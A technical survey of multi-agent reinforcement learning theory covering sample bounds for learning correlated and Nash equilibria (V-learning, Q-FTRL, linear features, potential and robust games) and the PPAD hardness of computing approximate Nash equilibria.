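V-learning, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, needs no simulator. Each player runs its own copy and observes only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. For every state s and step h, the player stores an estimate V_h(s) of what it will earn from there to the end, the number of visits so far, and a current policy. The estimates start at the largest possible value, H + 1 − h, and the policies start out uniform. At each step of an episode, the player does the following:

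1. It draws an action from its current policy for this state and step, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves V_h(s) towards r + V_{h+1}(s′) plus a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate.
3. It gives the loss (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H to a bandit algorithm that handles only this state and step, and receives an updated policy.

The bonus biases the value estimates upward, so rarely visited states look attractive until the player has gathered enough evidence about them.

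V-learning is named for the values of states, which theorists write as V. Algorithms that extend ordinary Q-learning to games store a value, written as Q, for every joint action in every state. In a game with 100 states, ten steps and ten players who have ten actions each, a table of Q-values has 10^13 entries for each player, while a table of V-values has 1,000.

Since a player has no values for individual actions, V-learning chooses among them with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which keeps regret low against any sequence of losses, even one that an opponent chooses. The player needs this guarantee because an action's average payoff is not fixed, as it is in an ordinary bandit problem, but drifts as the other players' policies and the estimates for the next step change. The algorithm only needs to observe the loss of the action taken. After t visits to a state, player i's average regret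 there is at most about √(H A_i / t), on a scale where the largest loss is 1. The other players' actions affect the size of the losses but not this formula, so the number of joint actions does not enter the bound.

### Rebuilding a policy from the history of play

The players' final policies need not form an equilibrium, since no-regret guarantees apply to averages over time. V-learning therefore outputs a procedure for replaying the training history. Before play begins, the players draw a past episode k at random. At each step, they look up all visits to their current state at that step before episode k, draw one, and play the policies they held at that visit. The episode of that visit becomes the new k for the next step.

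The players go back to earlier episodes because they calculated their estimates from earlier ones. The estimate for a state at step 1 used the step 2 values from some earlier episode, and those values reflected still earlier play. By following this chain backwards, the players reproduce the play whose value they estimated.

All players have to draw the same episodes, so they need a common random seed. Training requires no communication, but the seed has to be broadcast before the players use the output policy. Each player then acts separately. This policy depends on all the states visited so far, so it isn't a Markov policy.

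Jin and colleagues prove that this procedure gives an ε-CCE after about H⁵ S max A_i / ε² episodes, a bound that depends only logarithmically on the number of players. Song and colleagues independently obtained the same rate with a similar algorithm. In two-player zero-sum games, the players can use separate seeds and reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in the same number of episodes.

Learning a CE requires a different bandit algorithm, one that guarantees low swap regret. Ordinary regret compares a player's record with always playing one fixed action, while swap regret compares it with changes such as "play paper wherever you played rock". In a CE, no player can gain from such a change. Guaranteeing low swap regret increases the error by a factor of √A_i, so V-learning needs about H⁵ S (max A_i)² / ε² episodes to find a CE.

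The lower bound for episodes is of order H³ S max A_i / ε², and V-learning's rate for CCE exceeds it by a factor of H². One factor of H comes from its averaging. Early estimates rely on poor values for later steps, so V-learning gives the t-th visit a large weight of (H + 1)/(H + t). With H = 10, the most recent tenth of the visits carries about 69% of the total weight, and the effective number of samples is much smaller than the number of visits. Jin and colleagues suggest that a finer regret analysis that accounts for how much the losses vary could remove the other factor.

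### Q-FTRL and adaptive sampling

Li, Chi and colleagues assume a simulator and avoid both the joint action space and the extra factors of H. Their algorithm, Q-FTRL, is named after follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard family of no-regret methods. It works backwards from the last step of the game, finishing each step before moving to the previous one.

At each step, the algorithm runs K rounds. In every round, each player tests each of its own actions once in every state. To test "dare" on the open road, for example, driver 1 fixes that action, driver 2 draws an action from its current policy, and the simulator returns a next state. The reward plus the estimated value of that next state is one noisy measurement of how good "dare" is against driver 2's current policy. Driver 1 averages these measurements for each action and updates its policy, giving each action a probability proportional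 to the exponential of a constant times its average.

One round uses S × (A_1 + … + A_m) samples at each step. About H³/ε² rounds are enough, up to logarithms, so the total for an ε-CCE is

H⁴ S (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_m) / ε² samples.

The sampling is adaptive because the players' policies determine which joint actions are simulated. Sampling every state and action equally often has no disadvantage in a single-player problem, but in a game it uses nearly all the data on joint actions that the players would hardly ever choose. Q-FTRL still gives each player reliable information about its own alternatives, because a player considering a deviation only needs to know how each of its actions performs on average against the others' play.

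Working backwards also makes the values for later steps final before the algorithm uses them, so it doesn't have to discount early data as heavily as V-learning does. A learner that can only play episodes from the start can't work backwards, because it can't sample step 7 in every state before it has learned how to get there. The last saving in H comes from a regret bound based on the variance of the estimates, similar to the argument for the plug-in method.

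Q-FTRL outputs a Markov policy. In each state, the players jointly draw one of the K rounds and play the policies they held in that round. In two-player zero-sum games, each player can instead play its own average policy, which gives an ε-Nash equilibrium from H⁴ S (A_1 + A_2) / ε² samples. This sample count is within a factor of two of the lower bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Ten players with ten actions each

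Take a game with S = 100 states, H = 10 steps, ten players with ten actions each, and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the most a player can earn. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give the following numbers of sampled transitions:

| Method and target | Access | Ten players | Twenty players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in method, Nash or CCE | simulator | 10^16 | 10^26 |
| Q-FTRL, CCE | simulator | 10^8 | 2 × 10^8 |
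| V-learning, CCE | episodes | 10^9 (10^8 episodes) | 10^9 |
| V-learning, CE | episodes | 10^10 (10^9 episodes) | 10^10 |
| Lower bound for any method | simulator | 10^7 | 10^7 |

At a million samples per second, the plug-in method would take over 300 years and Q-FTRL less than two minutes.

These figures show how the requirements grow, but they are poor estimates of actual running times. Q-FTRL's guarantee includes a logarithm raised to the fourth power. This factor is about 1.5 million in this example for a failure probability of 1%, so the theorem requires around 10^14 samples, before multiplying by its unspecified constant. The plug-in method's guarantee has a single logarithm, which raises its requirement to about 4.5 × 10^17 samples. Including the logarithms reduces Q-FTRL's advantage with ten players from a factor of 100 million to 3,000. With twenty players, its advantage is enormous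 with or without them. The fourth power may well be an artifact of the proof technique.

Storage can also become a problem because V-learning has to keep its old policies. Jin and colleagues bound the space by H S K (A_1 + … + A_m) numbers, where K is the number of episodes. In the example this is 10^13, as many entries as a complete table of joint-action probabilities. An episode changes each player's policy in only one state per step, so storing just the changes would take about 10^11 numbers.

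With only two players, avoiding the joint action space may not be worth the extra factors of H. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) compares algorithms that learn zero-sum games by playing them. V-learning needs H⁶ S (A_1 + A_2) / ε² sampled transitions, while optimistic Nash value iteration, which estimates every joint action, needs H⁴ S A_1 A_2 / ε². With H = 10 and ten actions each, the second formula is 20 times smaller. However, optimistic Nash value iteration reaches this rate only after about S³ A_1 A_2 H⁴ samples. With 100 states, that is 10^12 samples, for which the formula already gives ε = 0.01, so the advantage may shrink or disappear at coarser accuracies.

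### What players give up by settling for a CCE

The large reduction in samples for many-player games applies only to CCE and CE. Both V-learning and Q-FTRL require players to share random draws when they play the learned policies. Teammates or copies of one program can do this easily, but competitors who have never met may have no way to. If each player draws a past episode separately, the guarantee no longer holds outside two-player zero-sum games.

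A CCE can also consist entirely of dominated actions. Take the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, in which a referee recommends the same random action to both players, and suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.5 to each player. Give each player a second copy of every action that works the same way but yields 0.1 less, so that the original dominates the copy. If the referee always recommends copies, the players always tie and each gets 0.4 per round. A player who instead commits in advance to a single action wins, loses and ties equally often, and gets at most about 0.17 per round on average. Neither player can gain by committing this way, so the arrangement is an exact CCE.

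This arrangement isn't a CE, since a player who hears "costly rock" would switch to ordinary rock. But approximate CE can have a similar problem. An action is iteratively dominated if it becomes dominated after one or more rounds of discarding dominated actions. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) cites games where, unless ε is exponentially small, the players always use such actions in some ε-CE. A tiny probability of one bad action can make a second bad action worth playing more often, which can justify a third, and so on. The same paper shows that a learner can't just remove these actions first, because deciding whether a given action survives the elimination can take exponentially many samples.

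Finding an ε-CCE also requires little knowledge of the game. The ten-player example has 10^13 combinations of state, step and joint action, and a run of Q-FTRL with 10^8 samples covers at most one in 100,000 of them. Those samples are enough to show that no player gains much by deviating alone from the learned policy, but they leave nearly all other joint behaviour untested.

### Sampling before the rewards are known

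The savings also depend on whether the learner knows the rewards while it samples. Zhang and colleagues call learners that find out the rewards only after sampling reward-agnostic. This case arises when engineers keep adjusting a reward function and want to reuse the same data, or when one simulated world has to serve several tasks.

For two-player zero-sum games, the lower bound with known rewards is of order S (A_1 + A_2) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²). In the reward-agnostic case it rises to

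S A_1 A_2 / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

and the plug-in method matches it up to logarithms. The simplest method is therefore close to optimal when the rewards come later. Its data can also serve many reward functions. With M of them, fixed in advance but unknown during sampling, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of M.

To see why the product A_1 A_2 appears, suppose the rewards, once revealed, make one of player 2's actions far better for player 2 than all the others. Player 2 will use it, and player 1 then faces a bandit problem with A_1 arms against that one action. A learner given the rewards in advance could concentrate its samples on that problem, but without them it has to solve A_2 such problems, one for each action player 2 might prefer. When player 2 has only one action, the difference disappears, so researchers studying single-player learning had little reason to separate the two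 cases.

A similar bound holds for learners without a simulator. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that exploring a two-player Markov game without seeing rewards requires on the order of H² S A_1 A_2 / ε² episodes.

The same reasoning extends to more players. With ten players, rewards revealed later could give each of the other nine a clear favourite among its ten actions, which makes 10^9 possible combinations of favourites. Player 1 would need to know its best action against whichever combination occurs. A CCE is no easier to find, because players with a clear favourite play it almost all the time in any approximate CCE. Data collected to work for any later choice of rewards must therefore cover nearly every joint action, so algorithms like V-learning and Q-FTRL can't avoid the exponential growth in this setting.

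### Whether the largest action set determines the true rate

With known rewards and a simulator, the lower bound scales with the size of the largest action set, while Q-FTRL's sample count scales with the sum of all the action set sizes, which can be up to m times larger. The current conjecture is that some algorithm can match the lower bound and learn a CCE from H⁴ S max A_i / ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. V-learning's sample count already depends on max A_i rather than the sum, and exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of H². For play from a fixed starting state, the best known guarantee therefore exceeds the lower bound by a factor of at most min(m, H²), which is ten in the example.

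Q-FTRL's sum arises because each player draws its own samples to test its own actions. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) removes the sum by sharing samples among the players. In each round, every player draws an action, the simulator returns a batch of next states for that joint action, and all players use the same batch to update their policies. Wang developed the method for robust games, in which players judge a policy by the worst case over transition probabilities close to the estimated ones. These games require a batch because a single next state can't give an unbiased estimate of a worst case.

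If the worst case includes only the true probabilities, the game is an ordinary one and Wang's bound becomes H⁹ S max A_i / ε⁴. This bound has the conjectured dependence on the action sets but much higher powers of H and 1/ε. In the ten-player example, it gives 10^12 samples, 10,000 times as many as Q-FTRL needs. Wang still lists the simulator rate for ordinary games as scaling with the sum of the A_i.

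Work on learning from episodes hasn't closed the other gap. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) studies games in which a player's immediate reward depends on its own action and on a total over the other players, such as overall electricity demand. A player who observes the total can work out the immediate reward that each of its other actions would have brought. This tightens the regret bounds at individual states when the total is predictable, but the guarantee for finding a CCE is still of order H⁵ S max A_i / ε² episodes. As of November 2026, no algorithm, with or without a simulator, had been proved to achieve both scaling with max A_i and the best possible dependence on H and ε in general many-player games.

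## Structure that reduces the samples needed in large state spaces

The number of samples that V-learning and Q-FTRL need does not scale with the number of joint actions, but it still scales with the number of states, S. The lower bound on samples is also proportional to S, which is often enormous. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023) note in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* that Go has up to 3^361 states, or about 10^172, since each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white. No learner can visit more than a tiny fraction of them, so a table with one entry per state would stay almost empty.

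The lower bound covers all games with S states, including games in which learning about one state gives no information about any other. Proving that fewer samples suffice requires assuming some structure that excludes most of these games. For large state spaces, the usual assumption is that states resemble one another in a way the learner knows in advance.

### Values built from a few features

Function approximation replaces the table of values with a formula that has a limited number of adjustable parameters. In the linear version, the designer supplies a feature map φ_i that turns each state s and action a_i of player i into d numbers. The player's value is then a weighted sum of these features:

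Q_i(s, a_i) = θ_1 φ_{i,1}(s, a_i) + … + θ_d φ_{i,d}(s, a_i).

The learner estimates only the d weights θ at each step of the game, and a visit to any state helps estimate all of them. Suppose a game has a million states that fall into ten kinds, and states of the same kind have the same rewards and transition probabilities. If a player has ten actions, one feature for each pair of kind and action is enough. The player then estimates 100 weights per step instead of ten million table entries.

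Earlier work on games used features of the state and the joint action. With a separate feature for every table entry, this takes S × A_1 × … × A_m features, so the number again grows exponentially with the number of players. Cui and colleagues, and independently Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, proposed that each player model only the value of its own actions, averaged over what the others do. With this approach, called independent linear function approximation, player i needs only S × A_i features, even with a separate feature for every entry.

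The average changes whenever another player changes policy, so old data become misleading. V-learning handles this by running a separate bandit algorithm in every state, but this method doesn't extend to states that share weights. Both papers instead use policy replay, in which the learner stores old policies rather than old data. For each update, the learner replays a mixture of the old policies to reach a wide range of states, lets the players act there, and fits new weights to the resulting data. The updates work backwards from the last step, as in Q-FTRL.

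Replay can require many episodes. If the learner updates after each of T episodes and every update replays up to T episodes, the total is around T². Since T must be of order 1/ε², the total grows like 1/ε⁴. Wang and colleagues have the learner update only when the data have grown by a constant factor since the last update, which takes about log T updates and brings the total back to order 1/ε².

### Comparing the linear bounds

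The values in the last column below are for ten players with ten actions each, H = 10, d = 100 and ε = 1. They omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Episodes for an ε-CCE | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V-learning, one estimate per state | H⁵ S max A_i / ε² | 10^6 × S |
| Wang and colleagues | d⁴ H⁶ m² (max A_i)⁵ / ε² | 10^21 |
| Cui and colleagues | d⁴ H¹⁰ m⁴ / ε⁴ | 10^22 |

Neither linear bound depends on S, but in this example they improve on V-learning only if the game has more than about 10^15 states. The bounds also depend on different powers of ε, and at ε = 0.1 the two linear figures rise to 10^23 and 10^26.

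The fifth power of the number of actions appears in Wang and colleagues' bound because they explore by choosing actions uniformly at random. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) removes this factor and keeps the 1/ε² rate, so its bound depends only logarithmically on the number of actions. Wang and colleagues' framework needs an upper limit, fixed before the data arrive, on the error of each new policy. Finding such a limit for more efficient exploration is an open problem in bandit theory. Dai and colleagues show that a limit computed from the data is enough if it holds with high probability and is small on average.

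Their bound leaves out a factor of log S, which is only about 400 for Go but is infinite when states are continuous. Dai and colleagues also report Fan and colleagues' bound of m²d²H⁶/ε² samples, which is 10^12 in the example. This bound requires a simulator that the learner can restart from any state it has already visited.

These results use different assumptions, so the formulas alone don't show which is best. Wang and colleagues assume that a player's values are exactly linear whenever every other player picks the action with the highest weighted sum of its own features. Cui and colleagues assume linearity for whatever policies their algorithm needs to evaluate, which Wang and colleagues regard as a more complex set. But Cui and colleagues allow the values to be approximately linear, and the error in their guarantee grows in proportion to the deviation from linearity. Dai and colleagues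 assume that both the transitions and the rewards are linear in the features.

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm for functions that needn't be linear, but it finds a weaker equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to another policy from a chosen class. A player can still have a large incentive to switch to a policy outside that class. They construct a game in which no player gains by switching to any Markov policy, yet a player who uses the history of play can gain at least H/4.

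### A general measure of difficulty

Linearity is sufficient for learning from few samples, but it may not be necessary. In *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023) look for a quantity that gives both upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed for any class of games. They assume that one learner controls all the players and has a list of candidate games that includes the true one.

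Their measure, the multi-agent decision-estimation coefficient, is the value of a contest between the learner and an adversary. It starts from a reference game. The learner chooses a way of exploring, q, and a final way of playing, p. The adversary then chooses a candidate game that exploration can barely distinguish from the reference, and the learner pays the total amount that the players could gain by deviating from p in that game. In symbols, with δ for the limit on how different the data may look,

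dec(δ) = max over references R, min over p and q, max over games M of [ gap of p in M ],

where M must satisfy D²(M, R) ≤ δ² on average under q. Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. Between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time, it is about 0.0025. Telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/0.0025 = 400 flips.

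By the same reasoning, after T rounds the learner still can't reliably distinguish games whose squared distance is below about 1/T. Foster and colleagues prove that some algorithm achieves a gap of about dec(δ) with δ² = log N / T, where N is the number of candidate games. They also prove that every algorithm has a gap of at least about dec(δ) on some candidate game, but with a smaller δ that solves dec(δ) = δ² m T.

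The difference between the two values of δ can be large. For CCE in two-player one-step games with noisy payoffs, dec(δ) is about δ√(A_1 + A_2). The lower bound is then (A_1 + A_2)/ε rounds, but the number actually needed is of order (A_1 + A_2)/ε². With ten actions each and ε = 0.01, these come to 2,000 and 200,000 rounds.

A sharper analysis of this kind of measure cannot remove the difference. Foster and colleagues construct two classes of two-player zero-sum games and match each game in one class with a game in the other. Matched games have identical average payoffs, and the distance between any two games equals the distance between their matches. Any measure that depends only on payoffs and pairwise distances must therefore assign both classes the same difficulty. Yet a learner can find an ε-Nash equilibrium in about 1/ε rounds in the first class, while the second requires about 1/ε².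 The result also holds for other standard measures of distance, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a single player, a version of the coefficient determines the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, when the list of candidates is short.

Games are different because the learner can't observe the gap it wants to minimise. When both drivers in Chicken swerve, each sees its own payoff of 6 but not the 7 it could have earned by daring. Learning an equilibrium is therefore a one-player problem whose hidden reward is the negative of the gap. Foster and colleagues also prove the converse, that any one-player problem with hidden rewards can be turned into a two-player zero-sum game that is almost equally hard. They design the second player's actions so that the best decisions in the original problem become Nash equilibria. The rewards in this game are visible in principle, but the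 game is so large that finding the informative ones would take too much exploration.

The upper bound also contains log N, which is of order A^m for unrestricted one-step games with m players and A actions each. For CCE and CE, Foster and colleagues can replace log N with the logarithm of the number of deviations available to a player, but they have to add all mixtures of candidate games to the list. This works well for one-step games with linear or convex payoffs, but it gives loose bounds for Markov games because a mixture of two Markov games generally isn't a Markov game.

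### Potential games

All the linear bounds above are for CCE. To learn a Nash equilibrium among many players from few samples, theorists restrict how the players' interests relate. In a Markov potential game, there is a single function Φ of everyone's policies such that, whenever one player changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The simplest example is a game in which all players receive the same reward.

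One-step Chicken is also a potential game. Let Φ be 0 if both drivers dare, 2 if exactly one dares, and 1 if both swerve. A driver who switches from swerving to daring against a swerving opponent gains 7 − 6 = 1, and Φ rises from 1 to 2. Against a daring opponent, the same switch loses 2, and Φ falls from 2 to 0. Φ is highest at the two equilibria without randomisation. Matching pennies has no such function, because the players can cycle through all four outcomes with each switch benefiting the player who makes it.

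Song and colleagues use the potential in an algorithm called Nash-CA, which repeats the following steps:

1. It estimates each player's value under the current policies.
2. For each player in turn, it fixes the others' policies and runs a one-player learning algorithm to find a near-best response.
3. If some player's estimated gain exceeds ε/2, it switches the player with the largest gain to its new policy. Otherwise it stops.

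Every switch raises Φ by at least about ε/4, and Φ can rise by at most mH in total, so the algorithm stops after at most 4mH/ε rounds. Each round takes about H³ S (A_1 + … + A_m) / ε² episodes when ε is small, which gives a total of

m H⁴ S (A_1 + … + A_m) / ε³ episodes.

A second term has S² in place of S and ε² in place of ε³, so it is larger than the first whenever ε exceeds 1/S. In the earlier example with ten players, 100 states and ε = 1, it gives 10^11 episodes, and doubling the number of players only quadruples that number.

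Nash-CA finds an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Song and colleagues prove that finding one requires at least on the order of H² (A_1 + … + A_m) / ε² episodes, so the sum over players is unavoidable, though it may not be for CCE. The equilibrium can also give the players low rewards. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If Nash-CA starts with both on A, it stops there because neither player gains by switching alone.

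Cui and colleagues combine the same idea with linear features. Their algorithm needs about m²H⁷d⁴/ε³ episodes, which does not depend on the number of states S. They also apply it to congestion games, where each player picks a set of facilities, such as roads, and the reward from each facility depends only on how many players use it. With F = 20 roads, a player may have up to 2^20 actions, about a million, but only 20 features matter. For ten players and ε = 0.1, the bound of m²F²/ε³ is 40 million rounds.

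### Potential games with hidden states

Nash-CA assumes every player sees the full state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies players who each have a private state and see only noisy observations of it. Only a player's own actions affect its state, but rewards depend on all players. One of the paper's examples is a set of devices sharing a radio channel.

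In such games, the best action may depend on everything a player has seen so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume filter stability, under which each new step multiplies the effect of earlier beliefs about the state by 1 − ρ. A policy that uses only the last L observations then gives values within 4H²(1 − ρ)^(L−1) of the correct ones. In a game of H = 10 steps with ρ = 0.9, a window of five steps keeps this error to 0.04. With ρ = 0.5, keeping the error to 0.1 requires a window of 13 steps, which is longer than the game.

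Each player learns from its own observations, actions and rewards, without communicating. It estimates how its recent history evolves, works out the best action for each history, and shifts its policy slightly towards that action. The steps are small because players who all switch to their best responses at once can cycle forever. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that at least one policy reached along the way is an ε-Nash equilibrium after a quasi-polynomial number of samples. The exponent grows only logarithmically, and the number of players appears only in the base, so the bound isn't exponential in the number of players.

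The bound is still very large. Let β be the smallest probability of any observation in any state. With two actions, a five-step window and β = ε = 0.1, one factor of the bound is 2^12 / (β^10 ε^12), or about 4 × 10^25.

The assumptions also exclude many familiar games. Filter stability requires states to keep changing and observations to be noisy. A card game fails this condition if a card stays hidden for a whole hand, because the card never changes and old evidence about it never loses its value. The theorem also assumes that the policies the algorithm produces reach the histories a best response would reach. A constant κ measures how much more often the best response reaches them, and the number of samples grows like κ⁴, which is a factor of 10^12 when κ = 1,000. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave open which games have a small κ.

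### Large populations of similar players

Another way to remove the dependence on the number of joint actions is to assume that players are interchangeable. Suppose 100 identical players each choose between two actions, and a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose the first action. There are 2^100 joint actions but at most 200 different payoffs.

In a game where 100 players have the same payoffs and choose between two actions, finding an equilibrium takes fewer than 20 exact payoff queries. Let g(k) be what a player gains by choosing the first action rather than the second when k others choose the first. If g(0) is negative, everyone choosing the second action is an equilibrium, and if g(99) is positive, everyone choosing the first is one. Otherwise, a binary search takes seven steps to find a k where g changes from positive at k − 1 to negative at k.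 When exactly k players choose the first action, nobody gains by switching.

Mean-field games extend this idea to many steps and to populations so large that one player has no effect on the whole. They model the share of the population in each state rather than every individual player. An equilibrium consists of a policy and a path of these shares over time, where the policy is a best response to the path and the path results from everyone following the policy. Since all players are alike, data from any one of them also applies to the others.

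A real population is finite, so its shares fluctuate. If 10,000 players each choose independently between two actions, the share choosing the first has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points. This hardly matters in a one-step game with payoffs that vary smoothly with the share. Over many steps, however, errors can grow. If the dynamics double a deviation at every step, 0.5 points become 64 after seven steps. The approximation also fails if a few players are large enough to move the shares on their own.

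### Rules that may shift

All these guarantees apply to the game that produced the data. Robust Markov games extend them to a set of possible transition probabilities, with players planning for the worst case in the set. For example, if a wreck blocks the road half the time and the set allows any event's probability to change by up to 0.1, a driver who fears a blocked road plans for a 60% chance of one.

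*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) collects bounds showing that robustness increases the number of samples needed for learning. Shi and colleagues proved two of these bounds in 2024 for games with a table of states and a simulator. In the earlier example, with allowed changes of 0.1 and ε = 1, the method that samples every joint action needs about 10^16 samples. The method that adapts Q-FTRL needs about 10^11, compared with 10^8 for Q-FTRL in the ordinary game. The adapted method's sample count grows like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

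In the second method, each player considers shifts in the next-state probabilities after averaging over the other players' actions, which avoids a separate shift for every joint action. Gai and Shi use the same type of uncertainty in their linear version, which finds a robust ε-CCE from H⁹d³/ε⁴ simulator samples, or 10^15 with d = 100. The learner can't sample every state, so it samples a carefully chosen finite set of states and actions and uses the features to extend the results to the others.

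The designer has to choose the size of the set before learning starts, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger shifts. It also doesn't cover several players deviating together, because it applies only to changes in the rules.

### Whether a real game has the assumed structure

Linearity is a stronger assumption than it appears. Wang and colleagues prove that if a player's values must be linear for every possible policy of the other players, then at each step the players' actions affect what happens next in at most dm states. With d = 100 and ten players, the limit is 1,000 states per step, however many states the game has.

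The proof changes the other players' policies in only one state. If this alters player i's chances of reaching some next state, player i's weights must also change, say by a vector v. Nothing changes in the other states, so v must be orthogonal to all of their features, but it can't be orthogonal to the features of the changed state. The changed state's features therefore can't be a linear combination of the other states' features. Because the features are d-dimensional, there are at most d such states per player, and at most dm in all.

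This is why Wang and colleagues require linearity only for a restricted set of policies. Gai and Shi state their condition for every joint policy. Read literally, their condition allows infinitely many states, but the players can influence the transitions in only a few of them.

Restricting the policies creates a different problem. In the example with ten kinds of state, the features work as long as all players treat states of the same kind alike. If an opponent acts differently in two such states, the states have different values for player i, which player i's features can't represent. Players trained together can all use the same features, but an opponent from outside the training may not.

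Testing the assumption from data is also difficult. If one state in a million behaves differently from the rest of its kind, a learner that has sampled 10,000 states at random has a 99% chance of missing it. An opponent who knows about that state may be able to steer play towards it. The misfit in the theorem of Cui and colleagues is a worst case over policies, so it includes this possibility. Their algorithm doesn't need the size of the misfit as an input, but it can't estimate it either, so the guarantee contains a number the user doesn't know.

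Potential games are better in this respect, at least when the learner can use a table of states. Nash-CA stops only after searching for a profitable deviation for every player and finding none above its threshold. This check is valid in any Markov game, so if the game has no potential, the algorithm may exceed its bound on the number of rounds, but it has only a small probability of returning a bad policy as an equilibrium. In a game the size of Go, even finding one best response requires some assumption about unvisited states, and if that assumption is wrong, the check can pass when it shouldn't.

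## Obstacles that remain for independent learners and for fully known games

The bounds so far cover only the number of observations and place no limit on computation. Computation can be an obstacle even when the game is fully known. In a two-player game with 1,000 actions each, a million exact payoff queries reveal the whole payoff table. The learner must still compute an equilibrium from that table, and no known method finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game.

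### A search that always has an answer

A method counts as fast if its running time grows polynomially with the length of the input. To argue that a problem has no fast method, computer scientists usually prove it NP-hard, and such proofs typically rely on the difficulty of telling whether a solution exists. They don't suit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, because every finite game has one. In 1994, Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for searches that are certain to succeed but may take very long.

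The standard PPAD problem, End-of-a-Line, resembles the hidden path in Babichenko's proof. The searcher receives two short programs, one that computes the next string of bits on a path and one that computes the previous string. Each string has at most one successor and one predecessor, so the strings form separate paths and loops. The searcher also receives the start of one path and must find the end of that path or an endpoint of any other. The given path must end because there are only finitely many strings, but with 300-bit strings it can have nearly 2^300 steps. In Babichenko's version, the searcher could only ask about one corner at a time, whereas here it can read the programs, which might reveal a shortcut.

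PPAD contains every problem that a fast procedure can translate into End-of-a-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be translated into it in the same way, so a fast method for one PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-hard, even when the complete payoff table is given. The problem remains PPAD-hard if the players accept an error of 1/N^c, where N is the number of actions and c is any positive constant.

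Most researchers believe that PPAD-hard problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it. Part of the evidence comes from query bounds, which show that a fast method would have to analyse the programs' code rather than just run the programs. PPAD-hardness also describes only the worst case. Linear programming quickly solves every two-player zero-sum game with a known payoff table and finds an exact CCE of any game with a known table.

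### How much accuracy a fast method can reach

Finding a Nash equilibrium to within a constant error ε is easier. Suppose two players are in equilibrium, and each replaces its policy with an even mix over k actions drawn at random from it. If k is of order (log N)/ε², the average payoffs of all N actions hardly change. An approximate equilibrium of this form therefore always exists, and a program can find one by trying every choice of k actions for each player, with repeats allowed. This method, which Lipton, Markakis and Mehta published in 2003, takes time N raised to a power of order (log N)/ε².

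Rubinstein proved that the factor log N in the exponent is almost unavoidable, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. This hypothesis states that solving End-of-a-Line with programs of length n takes time 2^n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Rubinstein encodes such a problem in a two-player game where each player has roughly N = 2^√n actions. Then log₂ N is about √n, so 2^n is about N^(log₂ N). For some constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium therefore takes time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))). N^(log₂ N) is about 10^30 for a thousand actions and 10^120 for a million.

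Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showed that the factor 1/ε² in the exponent is also close to optimal. Halving the error roughly quadruples the exponent. This result also relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture that it is PPAD-hard to satisfy even most of the gates in a certain kind of circuit.

Results reported in autumn 2026 bear on both assumptions. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture that OpenAI released in September. It also cites preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's model Claude that report refutations of the original exponential time hypothesis, which is about a different problem, 3-SAT. The reported 3-SAT algorithms save only logarithmic factors in the exponent. The PPAD version of the hypothesis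 already allows for such savings, so these algorithms don't directly contradict it.

Polynomial-time methods can guarantee only large errors. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any play has an error of at most 1. Tang, Ding and Fang (2026) review the best guarantees in *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier*. For two players, the best guaranteed error fell from 0.3393 in 2008 to 1/3 in 2022 and 0.30919 in 2026. For three players, it is just above 1/2, from an algorithm that Li, Li and Deng discovered with the help of a language model.

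A method that guarantees error α for some number of players can be extended to one more player with a simple construction. With the newcomer fixed at any action s, the method gives strategies for the others, and b is the newcomer's best response to them. The newcomer then plays s with probability θ = 1/(2 − α) and b otherwise. The newcomer's error is at most θ, because b is optimal. Each of the others has an error of at most α when the newcomer plays s and at most 1 when it plays b, which averages to at most θα + (1 − θ) = θ. A single player can reach error 0, so repeating the construction guarantees error 1/2 for two players, 2/3 for three and 1 − 1/m for m.

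Tang and colleagues lower this error to about 1 − 1.5867/m for m players, when m is large enough. For 1,000 players, that would lower the guaranteed error only from 0.999 to 0.9984. Deng and colleagues explain this limited progress by showing that, under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, for every fixed error below 1 there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time method can guarantee it. Their proof turns a hard game into a larger one in which the average payoff is close to 0 however the players act. Unless the players' strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the hard game, every player could earn close to 1 by switching to another action.

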